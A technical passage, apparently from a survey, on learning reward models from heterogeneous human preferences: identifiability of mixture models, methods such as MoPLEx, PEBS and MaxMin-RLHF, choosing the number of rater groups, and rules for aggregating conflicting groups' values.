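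With two groups and three yes-or-no items, each bundle contains one item, and the sum is $2+2+2 = 6$, exactly the required 6. With four groups and five items in bundles of two, two and one, the sum is $4+4+2 = 10$, again exactly what is required. With $\kappa$ answer options per item, the condition becomes $p \ge 2\lceil \log_\kappa r \rceil + 1$, where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up.

| Groups | Yes-or-no items | Items with four options |
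|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 to 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 to 16 | 9 | 5 |

Smaller numbers might also work in some cases. The same people need to have answered the items, and the model assumes that answers are independent within each group.

"Generically identifiable" means that exceptions exist, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one. Real parameters aren't drawn at random, and some exceptions are ordinary. If two groups give the same answers to one of three items, such as a question about factual accuracy, that item doesn't help to separate them, leaving the analyst with only two items for five unknowns. If the groups differ only slightly on that item, unlimited data would still determine the parameters, but a realistic sample may not. The theorem also assumes that the number of groups is known.

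The result also doesn't automatically carry over to mixtures of reward functions, because the Bradley–Terry model allows only some combinations of probabilities, and these could in principle all be exceptions to it. Allman and colleagues had to address the same problem for models in which the analyst fixes the group shares in advance. With two groups and three yes-or-no items, the check is easy because the parameters are identifiable whenever the groups differ on every item, as they do in the running example.

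### Rankings and choices among three

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, explain it as drawing balls from a bag without putting them back. Each ball stands for one option and has a positive weight, and the chance of drawing it next is its weight divided by the total weight left in the bag. The order of drawing is the ranking. If the weights are $e^{r}$, the probability of ranking three replies in the order A, B, C is

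$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}.$$

Each group in a mixture has its own weights. A member of group 1 ranks the replies in the order P, R, Q with probability $0.867 \times 0.881 \approx 0.763$.

A ranking records several of one person's preferences. If members of the two camps rank P, R and Q, the compromise R comes second about 77% of the time. In an undecided population that prefers P to Q 59.6% of the time, with R halfway between them in reward, R comes second about 34% of the time. One ranking per rater can therefore distinguish two populations that one comparison of P with Q could not.

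Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed EM-DPO, make a general argument of this kind in the revised version of their paper. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises it as follows. When unobserved groups have systematically different preferences, pairwise choices alone can mix the groups' signals so that no analysis can separate them without further assumptions, and developers therefore need three-way or otherwise richer feedback. Like answers without rater codes, single comparisons can't show whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer B to C.

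Asking people to choose the best of three options works best when combined with pairwise comparisons. Together, the two camps would choose P about 53% of the time, R 12% and Q 36%. A single group that disliked R could produce the same figures, but comparing P and R directly would distinguish the two cases. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the single group would prefer P to R 82% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the two camps together. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, for two groups and at least four options, the mixture can be identified either from choices of the best option in sets of two, three and four or from rankings of each person's top three.

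Rankings of only three replies are not always enough, however. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable when there are $2k-1$ options or fewer. Their proof uses raters who are indifferent between all options except one. Applied to P, R and Q, it yields two populations like these:

| Population | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% of raters, who rank P first 40% of the time | 30% of raters, who rank P first 80% of the time |
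| Second | 80% of raters, who rank P first 60% of the time | 20% of raters, who rank P first 20% of the time |

Everyone is indifferent between R and Q. In both populations, P comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%, and each complete ranking is as common in one population as in the other. Someone indifferent between all three replies would rank P first a third of the time. By that standard, everyone in the first population leans towards P, whereas a fifth of the second leans against it. Collecting one ranking per person wouldn't show which population is the real one, however many people took part.

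With at least four options, two groups are always identifiable. For larger numbers of groups, Zhao and colleagues prove a generic result that starts at six options, which allow two groups; eight options allow six, and ten allow 24. They point out that a well-known analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs from rankings of five candidates. The negative result applies to four blocs when there are seven or fewer candidates, and the generic result doesn't cover five candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

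These theorems cover the case where each person ranks the same fixed options once. Raters who rank several sets of options under the same ID code provide more information. A reward function that uses the text of replies to connect different prompts can also add information.

### MoPLEx: lengthening rankings with generated replies

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, propose a way to overcome the limit without asking raters for anything more. In their example of the problem, half of the raters would rank four replies A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each rater ranks only three of the four, the results would be the same as if half preferred the order A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Only complete rankings show whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

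The algorithm has two stages:

1. For each prompt, the original language model writes additional replies. MoPLEx places them all, in no particular order, below the replies that raters ranked.
2. EM fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to the longer rankings. Each group has its own small set of added weights on a shared language model, with rewards defined as in DPO.

Calculating every reward for every group would take a lot of computing resources, so MoPLEx calculates rewards exactly for only a few replies per prompt and estimates the rest from gradients. The average squared relative error was about 5% or less in tests, and estimating cut memory use by up to two-thirds.

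Li and colleagues state that the mixture is identifiable from the longer rankings if there are at least as many generated replies as groups, raters ranked at least two replies, and no two generated replies have the same reward within a group. But this guarantee applies to data in which any reply, including a generated one, can be ranked first, and MoPLEx always ranks generated replies last. The proof also assumes that different groups give a generated reply different rewards, which the stated assumptions don't ensure.

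A simpler objection is that the generated replies contain no new human judgements. If two groups rank the original replies in the same way, adding the same kind of generated text to the bottom of each ranking will not distinguish them. The extra replies can still improve a fit, because they add the assumption that every group prefers the ranked replies to the generated ones. Li and colleagues call this assumption an approximation and report that over 81% of the generated replies scored below the existing ones.

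Researchers tested MoPLEx on data whose groups they already knew. UltraFeedback has rankings of four replies by four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Persona has pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. They compared MoPLEx with earlier methods, including single models and three mixture models, two of which are EM-DPO and MiCRo.

| Measure | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
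| Rankings placed in the right group, by chance | 25% | 8% |
| Best earlier mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Pairs of replies ordered correctly, best earlier method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Generated replies explain only part of MoPLEx's strong results on UltraFeedback. It still ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly without those replies, compared with 65.5% when it had them but used only one group. Four groups and four replies are well within the range where Zhao and colleagues' negative result applies, so much of the missing information probably came from the reward function's use of text across thousands of prompts.

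The 57.1% on Persona can't come from the choices alone. A comparison has two possible outcomes, and a method can assign each outcome to only one group. If 12 equally large groups judged the same pairs, even a method given all their preferences would place at most two in 12 comparisons correctly, or 17%. The prompts or replies must have revealed which profile was judging. The result still has some use, but it provides little evidence about groups that judge the same material.

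A simulation gives cleaner support for asking raters to rank more replies at once, because all of its rankings came from the simulated groups themselves. Each "reply" was a list of numbers, and each group ranked the lists by the number in a different position. With three or four groups, accuracy was close to chance even with 100,000 pairwise comparisons, whereas longer rankings recovered the groups.

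### Noise, strength of preference and disagreement

Even when an analyst can identify the groups, the size of their rewards remains ambiguous. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply each reward difference by a scale that depends on the rater's characteristics and works like the sensitivity parameter described earlier. Only the product affects the choices, so separating the scale from the rewards requires a known, fixed component in the scale. That component sets a unit of measurement, and an analyst can't tell from comparisons whether it is the right one.

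This matters when someone adds up rewards across groups. In the running example, P has an average reward of $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$, and Q has −0.4. But suppose group 2 cares twice as much and chooses twice as noisily. Its choices would look the same, but the averages would become −0.4 for P and 0.4 for Q, so we can't tell from the data which reply has the higher average reward. A pooled model doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* includes an example in which changing only how noisily the same users choose reverses DPO's ranking of two replies.

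Liu, Lu and Sun's model also allows the scale to be negative, and they interpret a negative scale as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. The scale can therefore make group 2's values look like errors, as the reliability in *RE-PO* can.

As the running example showed, a pooled Bradley–Terry model also confuses disagreement with small differences in reward. A Gaussian reward model tries to avoid this by giving each reply a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that a reply can be divisive without being mediocre. The probability of preferring A to B is then

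$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2 + s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't identify this model. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, adding a constant to every mean changes nothing. In this model, neither does multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A 59.6% majority could reflect means 0.34 apart with standard deviations of 1, or means 3.4 apart with standard deviations of 10.

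Their repair is to add two anchor labels to individual replies. One records whether the reply's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to marking it bad, normal or good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

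Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A reply that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reply that passes them 69% and 31% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons between the two replies would split evenly, but the labels show that the second is more divisive.

The repair identifies how widely rewards spread, but not whether raters form separate groups. If 60% of people rate P as good, 40% rate it as bad and nobody rates it as normal, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equal, so the formula for $s$ divides by zero. A normal distribution has most of its probability in the middle, so it can't represent a population in which nobody gives the middle rating.

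Few preference datasets include these labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them by dividing scores from other reward models or AI judges into categories at two thresholds. The estimated spread therefore describes human disagreement only if those scores vary as people's judgements do. Labels from human raters would be more direct evidence, but one rater's "good" may be another's "normal", so the model would again need to account for response bias.

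## Choosing the number of groups and testing whether they hold up

The identifiability theorems assume that the analyst knows how many groups there are, which isn't true with real raters. Analysts need a criterion beyond fit to the data to choose the number, because a model with an extra group can always reproduce the smaller model, so its best fit is never worse.

### Information criteria

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a model for each parameter:

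$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + p \log n,$$

where $L$ is the highest likelihood the model reaches, $p$ is its number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of raters. Lower is better.

Suppose 200 raters from the car-free streets example each compare P with R, R with Q, and P with Q. A model with one reward function for all raters has two parameters, because only the differences between the three options' rewards matter. A model with two groups has five parameters, two for each group's reward function and one for the share of raters in each group. The results below ignore sampling error.

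| Model | Parameters | $-2\log L$ | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2 | 815.8 | 10.6 | 826.4 |
| Two groups | 5 | 581.6 | 26.5 | 608.1 |

A third group would add three parameters, which would increase the penalty by 15.9. It couldn't improve the fit, because two groups already reproduce the frequencies exactly. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter instead of $\log n$, so under AIC a third group would increase the penalty by only 6.

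BIC is less useful for reward functions that score text. If each group's reward function has 4,096 coefficients, an extra group adds 4,097 parameters. With the 3,603 raters in Community Alignment, that raises BIC's penalty by about 33,600. To lower BIC, the extra group would have to reduce the average loss on each of the 233,319 choices by more than 0.07. That is a large reduction, since guessing between two replies gives a loss of 0.69. Neural networks and models with a penalty on large coefficients also have no clear parameter count.

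### Held-out prediction

Analysts can choose the number of groups by held-out prediction, which doesn't require counting parameters. They fit models with different numbers of groups to part of the data and compare how much probability each model gives to the answers left out. A sensible rule is to take the smallest number of groups whose score is within one standard error of the best. What the score measures depends on which answers are left out.

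Holding out some of each rater's items tests whether a rater's group helps predict their view of new items. Gürkan and Suchow ran this kind of test on 40 datasets. The held-out items must be substantially different from the training items. If two replies are nearly identical, with one in the training data and the other in the held-out data, a model can score well by repeating the rater's judgement of the first.

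Holding out whole raters tests whether the groups describe people outside the sample. A mixture has no advantage over a pooled model on a new rater's first comparison, so the analyst should either give the model a few of the rater's answers and predict the rest, or score all of the rater's answers together. In the running example, the average loss on a new rater's three answers, scored together, is 2.04 with one group and 1.45 with two.

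The hardest test is to leave a whole topic out of the fitting and then predict raters' replies on it. This is also the most relevant test for claiming that the groups differ in values. Groups fitted to replies about car-free streets might predict the same raters' views on parking charges but not on schools. That result would show a real division over transport, but it would not be evidence of two general outlooks.

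A good score on any of these tests doesn't prove that separate groups exist. Even if views vary continuously, three groups will usually predict better than one, because a person's group indicates roughly where they stand.

### Extra groups that come from the prior

A Bayesian analyst can treat the number of groups as one more unknown. One option is a mixture of finite mixtures, which puts a prior directly on that number. Another is the Dirichlet process that Gürkan and Suchow used.

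A Dirichlet process mixture can get the number of groups wrong even in very easy cases. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, considered data from a single normal distribution and a model whose groups are also normal, with the correct variance. As the data grow without limit, the probability the model assigns to there being only one group falls to zero.

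This happens because of how the prior treats small groups. With $n$ raters and $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that everyone is in one group is $1/n$. The probability that one particular rater is alone and everyone else is together is $1/(n(n-1))$. But any of the $n$ raters could be the one left out, so the total probability of such a split is $1/(n-1)$, slightly more than the $1/n$ for a single group.

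The data do little to rule these splits out. A group containing one ordinary rater fits that rater almost as well as the big group does, so in a large sample, splitting off one rater multiplies the likelihood by about 0.7 at worst. All the ways of splitting off two raters together have half as much prior probability as all the ways of splitting off one, those for three have a third as much, and so on. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without bound, so together these splits eventually outweigh the correct answer.

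Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that the probability of the true number of groups also fails to approach 1 for many other kinds of data, including discrete data, and for any finite number of groups. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to further models. The extra groups tend to be tiny. In a simulation with four true groups, a typical draw from the fitted model contained four large groups and two very small ones.

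Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that the model recovers the true number of groups in some cases if $\alpha$ is estimated from the data instead of fixed. For several groups, their proof requires that the groups' data don't overlap at all, but raters' answers nearly always overlap.

In samples of ordinary size, the prior is a fairly minor problem. In simulations, Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of components only to a limited degree, and a good method of summarizing the draws might correct this (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*). Models with a prior on the number of components often gave very similar results.

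### Extra groups that come from the wrong shape

Chaumeny and colleagues found much larger overestimates of the number of groups when the model assumed the wrong distribution within each group. A prior on the number of groups does not fix this. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that under mild conditions even a slight error in the assumed distribution makes the estimated number of groups grow without limit as data accumulate.

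Suppose the true distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve. Each added normal curve improves the fit, but no finite number fits exactly. Misfit that was too small to notice with little data becomes detectable with more, and the model adds another curve to remove it. If the analyst sets a maximum number of groups, the estimate typically reaches it.

In one test, Cai and colleagues generated data from two normally distributed groups and replaced 1% of the observations with draws from a different distribution. The estimated number of groups kept rising with the sample size. The same happened with real data on gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, where the estimate matched the known number of clusters with 100 cells but was too high with more.

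A mixture model can find two groups in a single population if the data are skewed. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed this in 2003 for growth mixture models, which sort people by how repeated measurements change over time. A skewed distribution has a long tail on one side, so a single normal curve, which is symmetrical, can't fit it well. The model may instead fit one curve to most of the people and a second to the tail, and an analyst may then describe the people in the tail as a distinct type.

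Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, reran this design with 500 samples per condition. Every sample came from one population, so two groups was always the wrong answer. The table shows how often BIC was still lower for two groups.

| People | Normal data | Slightly skewed | More skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
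| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

Larger samples stopped BIC from adding an unnecessary second curve when the data were normal, but going from 200 to 3,200 people made this error much worse when the data were skewed. This is because the improvement in fit from a second curve grows in proportion to the number of people, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. AIC was wrong in at least 72% of samples even when the data were normal.

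Using a distribution that allows skew and heavy tails within a group reduced BIC's error rate to zero in every condition. But an analyst has to know which distribution shape to allow. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues fitted four shapes to the reading scores of 3,856 children, BIC favoured four, five or six groups depending on the shape.

When raters answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, the number of groups can't grow forever, because the number of possible answer patterns is finite. But a wrong assumption can still create a false group. Suppose everybody is undecided between two replies, and a later question repeats the comparison with slightly different wording. If raters repeat their first choice, every rater's two answers match, whereas a one-group model predicts a match for only half of them. A model with two groups, one for each choice, would fit perfectly, even though nobody has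 a preference.

*Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* describes latent class methods as useful and suggests that earlier calls for caution may have been overstated. It also warns that choosing the number of classes by BIC alone can produce more than are useful.

### Descriptions without groups

Even when the number of groups is stable, groups may not be the best description of how people differ. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012), in *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, note that differences between people are often plausibly continuous, although theories seldom specify the shape of the distribution. Groups can then approximate the distribution, much as a histogram approximates a smooth curve.

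The simplest alternative to groups places each rater on one or more continuous dimensions. In the running example, let $\theta$ be a rater's support for car-free streets and let the rewards for P, R and Q be $2\theta$, 0 and $-2\theta$. The two groups have $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$. If $\theta$ instead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96, the rewards have exactly the same averages, variances and correlations as in the two-group model. But about 38% of raters then fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the two-group model has nobody.

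Muthén points out in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* that a model with $k-1$ continuous factors can perfectly fit the covariances that $k$ classes produce. Muthén regards the two models as complementary views of the same data. That is fair if the analyst only wants a summary, but a developer who tells the public that raters form two camps is making a claim that the covariances can't support.

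Partial membership is a compromise between groups and dimensions. PAL, for example, treats each rater as a blend of a few prototypes. A third option is to estimate separate parameters for each rater and make them more stable by pulling each estimate toward the average of all raters.

### PEBS: individual estimates shrunk towards the average

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a pooled reward function $r$ and converts its output into a predicted score for rater $j$:

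$$s_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ how generous the rater is. A rater with few ratings gives unreliable estimates of both, so PEBS moves each one towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate.

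Suppose offsets have a variance of 100 across raters, and single ratings have an error variance of 400. If a rater's five ratings average 20 points above the predictions, then $V_j = 400/5 = 80$ and the weight is 0.56, so PEBS raises the predictions for that rater by 11 points. With 50 ratings and the same average, PEBS would raise them by 18.5 points.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings left out of the fit and measuring the root-mean-square error on PRISM's slider scale.

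| Calibration | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines shrunk towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line to all raters. When Raj trained on each rater's earlier ratings and predicted the later ones, the reduction was 7.6%. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, it was 9.7%. PEBS needed at least five ratings per rater to beat the common line, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20. It made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM raters. Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities, because it moves the estimates for people with unusual views and few ratings furthest towards the average.

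Raj proposes treating differences in slope and offset as a fourth kind of pluralism, alongside Sorensen and colleagues' three. But most of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.5% on their own, compared with 0.7% for slopes alone. An offset adds the same number to the score of every reply, so it mostly captures response bias. The model correctly predicted the preferred reply in 68.3% of pairs with or without PEBS, because a rater's line can't change the order of two replies unless its slope is negative.

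The slopes do provide some evidence about groups. In the running example, the pooled reward puts P above Q, so everyone in group 2 would need a negative slope. Only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, so it is unlikely that many of them have preferences that are opposite to the majority's in general. The slopes don't rule out opposing groups on particular subjects, because each rater has a single slope for all conversations.

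Demographic labels were again a poor substitute for individual estimates. Raj tested six characteristics. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

### In-context reward adaptation

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many people's comparisons. The model then predicts a new person's next choice from a few of that person's comparisons, without further training.

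Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer version of the network, given only people's choices, can mispredict some new people even with unlimited examples. The network averages the examples, and this average is a curved function of the person's reward parameters. The network then applies one fixed linear transformation, which can't undo the curve for everyone. Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient, but their proof doesn't show this. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can recover one person's linear reward function from enough varied comparisons, so the limitation comes from the network, not the data.

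One solution is to add response times, on the theory that people choose faster when their preference is strong. Under a standard model of decision-making, the difference in reward between two replies is half the average of $z$ divided by the average of $t$, where $z$ is $+1$ if a person chooses the first reply and $-1$ if they choose the second, and $t$ is the time they take to choose.

Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated people and on 42 real participants who chose between pairs of snacks. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, on this task. "New" people were either simulated people from a different distribution or snack participants left out of training.

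| Test | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar kinds of people | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulation, new kinds of people | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Snacks, new people, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Snacks, new people, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times clearly helped, but they might not help as much with language models' replies. Choosing between snacks takes little reading, but the time to compare two long replies depends heavily on their length and the rater's reading speed. The method also still uses groups to some extent. It averages choices and times over several people, assuming they share a reward function, and in the snack experiment Sun and colleagues treated a small set of participants as one new "human type".

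### When groups are the better description

Groups work better than a continuous or individual model when few raters fall between groups and when different groups rank replies in different orders, rather than just giving higher or lower scores. They should also predict held-out answers better than those models when fitted to the same data. This advantage should be largest for raters with few answers, because two or three answers may be enough to place someone in a distinct group but not to estimate a whole reward function.

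Raj reports that P-GenRM, which clusters users around prototypes, had a lower error than PEBS on held-out PRISM conversations. This suggests that clustering may help, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of clustering.

An analyst may also choose groups for convenience. A developer who can afford to train only three versions of a language model needs to divide users somehow, even if their views vary continuously. The developer chooses the boundaries, so presenting the groups as communities found in the data would be misleading.

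### Testing the groups

The first test is to refit the model on resampled raters. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, keeping each person's answers together, and repeats the whole analysis a few hundred times, including the choice of the number of groups. It also helps to fit the model to random subsets of increasing size, such as a quarter, half and all of the raters. If the number of groups keeps rising with the number of raters, the within-group model is probably wrong.

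The next step is to measure how consistently the same people end up together across fits. Each fit numbers its groups arbitrarily, so the analyst compares pairs of raters instead of group numbers. The co-clustering matrix records, for each pair, the fraction of fits that put the two in the same group. The Rand index compares two fits by the share of pairs that both put together or both keep apart.

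The Rand index needs a correction for chance, because two random splits of raters into groups of 60% and 40% agree on about half of all pairs. If each rater has a 10% chance of switching groups between one fit and the next, the index is 0.82. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, it is only 0.64.

Stable groups can still be an artefact, because a mixture model can split a single skewed population in the same place every time. Analysts should therefore simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, as Anders and colleagues did with eigenvalues. Muthén describes a test that compares the skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of the simulated and real data. With 600 people from a single strongly skewed population, the test rejected the false two-group model essentially every time, but it usually failed to do so when the skew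 was mild.

The share of people who repeat their answer is another useful feature to compare in raters' data. It is also important to simulate from a realistic one-group alternative. Guerra-Peña and colleagues tried a test that simulates data from one normally distributed group and checks whether adding a second group improves the fit to the real data more than the fit to the simulated data. With 3,200 people and the more skewed data, the test wrongly supported two groups every time, because the simulated data had no skew. A better one-group alternative for raters would let their views vary continuously.

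Comparing the groups with demographic labels helps to interpret them. If almost everyone in a group answered in the same language, the translation may be responsible. If the groups don't match the demographic labels, the analyst can check whether they predict held-out answers better than the labels do. Links with other variables are weaker evidence of distinct groups than they seem. As Muthén notes, if people differ only by degree on some trait, splitting them into a high and a low group will still produce groups with different outcomes.

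Finally, the raters themselves can check the descriptions. The analyst writes a short account of what each group prefers and shows each rater two of them in random order, one for the rater's own group and one for another. The second description is needed because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. If 27 of 40 raters pick their own group's description, they are unlikely to be guessing, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. Raters should also be able to answer "neither" or "in between". If many choose "in between", a continuous or individual model would probably fit their views better.

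## Deciding how a model should act on several groups' values

Suppose the two groups in the car-free streets example pass every test. Group 1, with 60% of raters, gives P, R and Q rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and group 2 gives them −2, 0 and 2. The developer still has to decide what the language model should reply, because a fitted mixture contains no rule for settling conflicts between groups. The table shows the average reward each group receives under four possible rules.

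| Rule | What the model replies | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Always P | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Best worst case | Always R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching shares | P 60% of the time, Q 40% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.08 |
| Steering | P to group 1, Q to group 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging gives group 2 its least favourite reply in every conversation. The worst-case rule gives nobody their favourite, and it rates a compromise the same as choosing between P and Q at random, since both give each group an average of 0. Matching shares represents both views across many conversations, but 40% of group 1's members get the reply they like least.

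Steering looks best, but the model has to know each user's group. If it guesses from one choice between P and R, it misplaces 12% of users and the average reward falls to 1.52. A choice between P and Q is more informative and gives an average reward of 1.93. Steering also assumes that a reply matters only to the user who receives it. But a city can have only one policy for its streets, and someone thinking about that policy may benefit more from hearing the other side's case.

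### The rule hidden in a pooled model

A developer who fits one pooled reward function has also chosen a rule, usually without noticing. If raters make all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting pooled rewards are about 0.23 for P, 0 for R and −0.23 for Q, so training on them favours P.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a fit always ranks replies by their Borda count. In the voting rule of that name, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. For comparisons, the equivalent is a reply's average chance of beating the others, which is 58.6% for P, 50% for R and 41.4% for Q. The reason is that at the best fit, each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

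$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b).$$

Raising $r(a)$ raises the left side, so replies that win more often must have higher rewards. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward function can assign any reward to any reply.

A well-known weakness of Borda's rule is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If 100 raters rank the three replies exactly as their groups prefer, P gets 120 points, R gets 100 and Q gets 80. If the 40 members of group 2 instead pretend to like R best and Q second, R gets 140 points and wins. Raters who know how a developer will use their answers could do the same.

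### Comparing rewards between people

The pooled model and the highest average reward both favour P in this example, but they can disagree in other cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour a reply worth 0 to everyone, so a pooled model learns to leave the information out.

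The two rules agree under some conditions, such as when people's rewards differ from the average by independent random amounts drawn from the same distribution for every reply. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone.

An earlier section showed that group 2 in the running example might care more than its fitted rewards suggest and choose more noisily. If it cares $c$ times as much, P's average reward is $1.2 - 0.8c$ and Q's is $0.8c - 1.2$, so Q has the higher average reward when $c$ exceeds 1.5.

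The worst-case rule has the further problem of needing a common zero point. Adding 3 to all of group 2's rewards changes none of that group's choices, but P then gives the groups 2 and 1, R gives them 0 and 3, and Q gives them −2 and 5. The single reply with the best worst case is now P instead of R. Adding a constant doesn't change which reply averaging picks, because it raises every reply's average equally. Steering and matching shares avoid both problems because they use only each group's own ranking.

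Scores on a shared scale would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on true utilities recovers their average, but real scores contain response bias. Another option is to score each person's favorite reply 1 and their least favorite 0. This gives everyone the same stake in the outcome, which is a decision about fairness because the data can't show that their stakes are equal.

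Even after such a decision, the developer has to choose how much extra weight the worse-off group should get. Shapira and colleagues describe work on a family of rules, called weighted $p$-means, that runs from averaging to the worst case. On the 0–1 scale, with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two groups, the value of a reply is

$$M_p = \big(0.6\,u_1^{\,p} + 0.4\,u_2^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, and lowering $p$ gives more weight to the group that does worse. P gives the groups 1 and 0, while R gives both 0.5. P scores higher at $p = 1$, by 0.6 to 0.5, but R scores higher once $p$ falls below about 0.74. A fairly small concern for inequality therefore changes which reply is better. To avoid committing to one value of $p$, Shapira and colleagues propose a small portfolio of models that is nearly optimal across many such rules, from which people make the final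 choice. Here, one model that replies with P and another with R would be enough for every value of $p$ up to 1, if each model has to give a single reply.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-case rule to language models. They fit a reward function for each group with a version of EM that assigns every user outright to one group. Then they look for the distribution over replies $q$ that solves

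$$\max_q \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[r_k(y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_0),$$

where $q_0$ is the original language model and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model towards that group's reward function.

Their theoretical argument is an "impossibility result" for training on a single reward function. It sets a lower bound on the gap between what a group gets from the pooled model and what it would get from its own model. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. The main idea is right, but it supports the worst-case rule less than it seems to, because any single model leaves a gap for some group if the groups' ideal models differ. In the running example, R leaves both groups 2 points short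 of their favourite.

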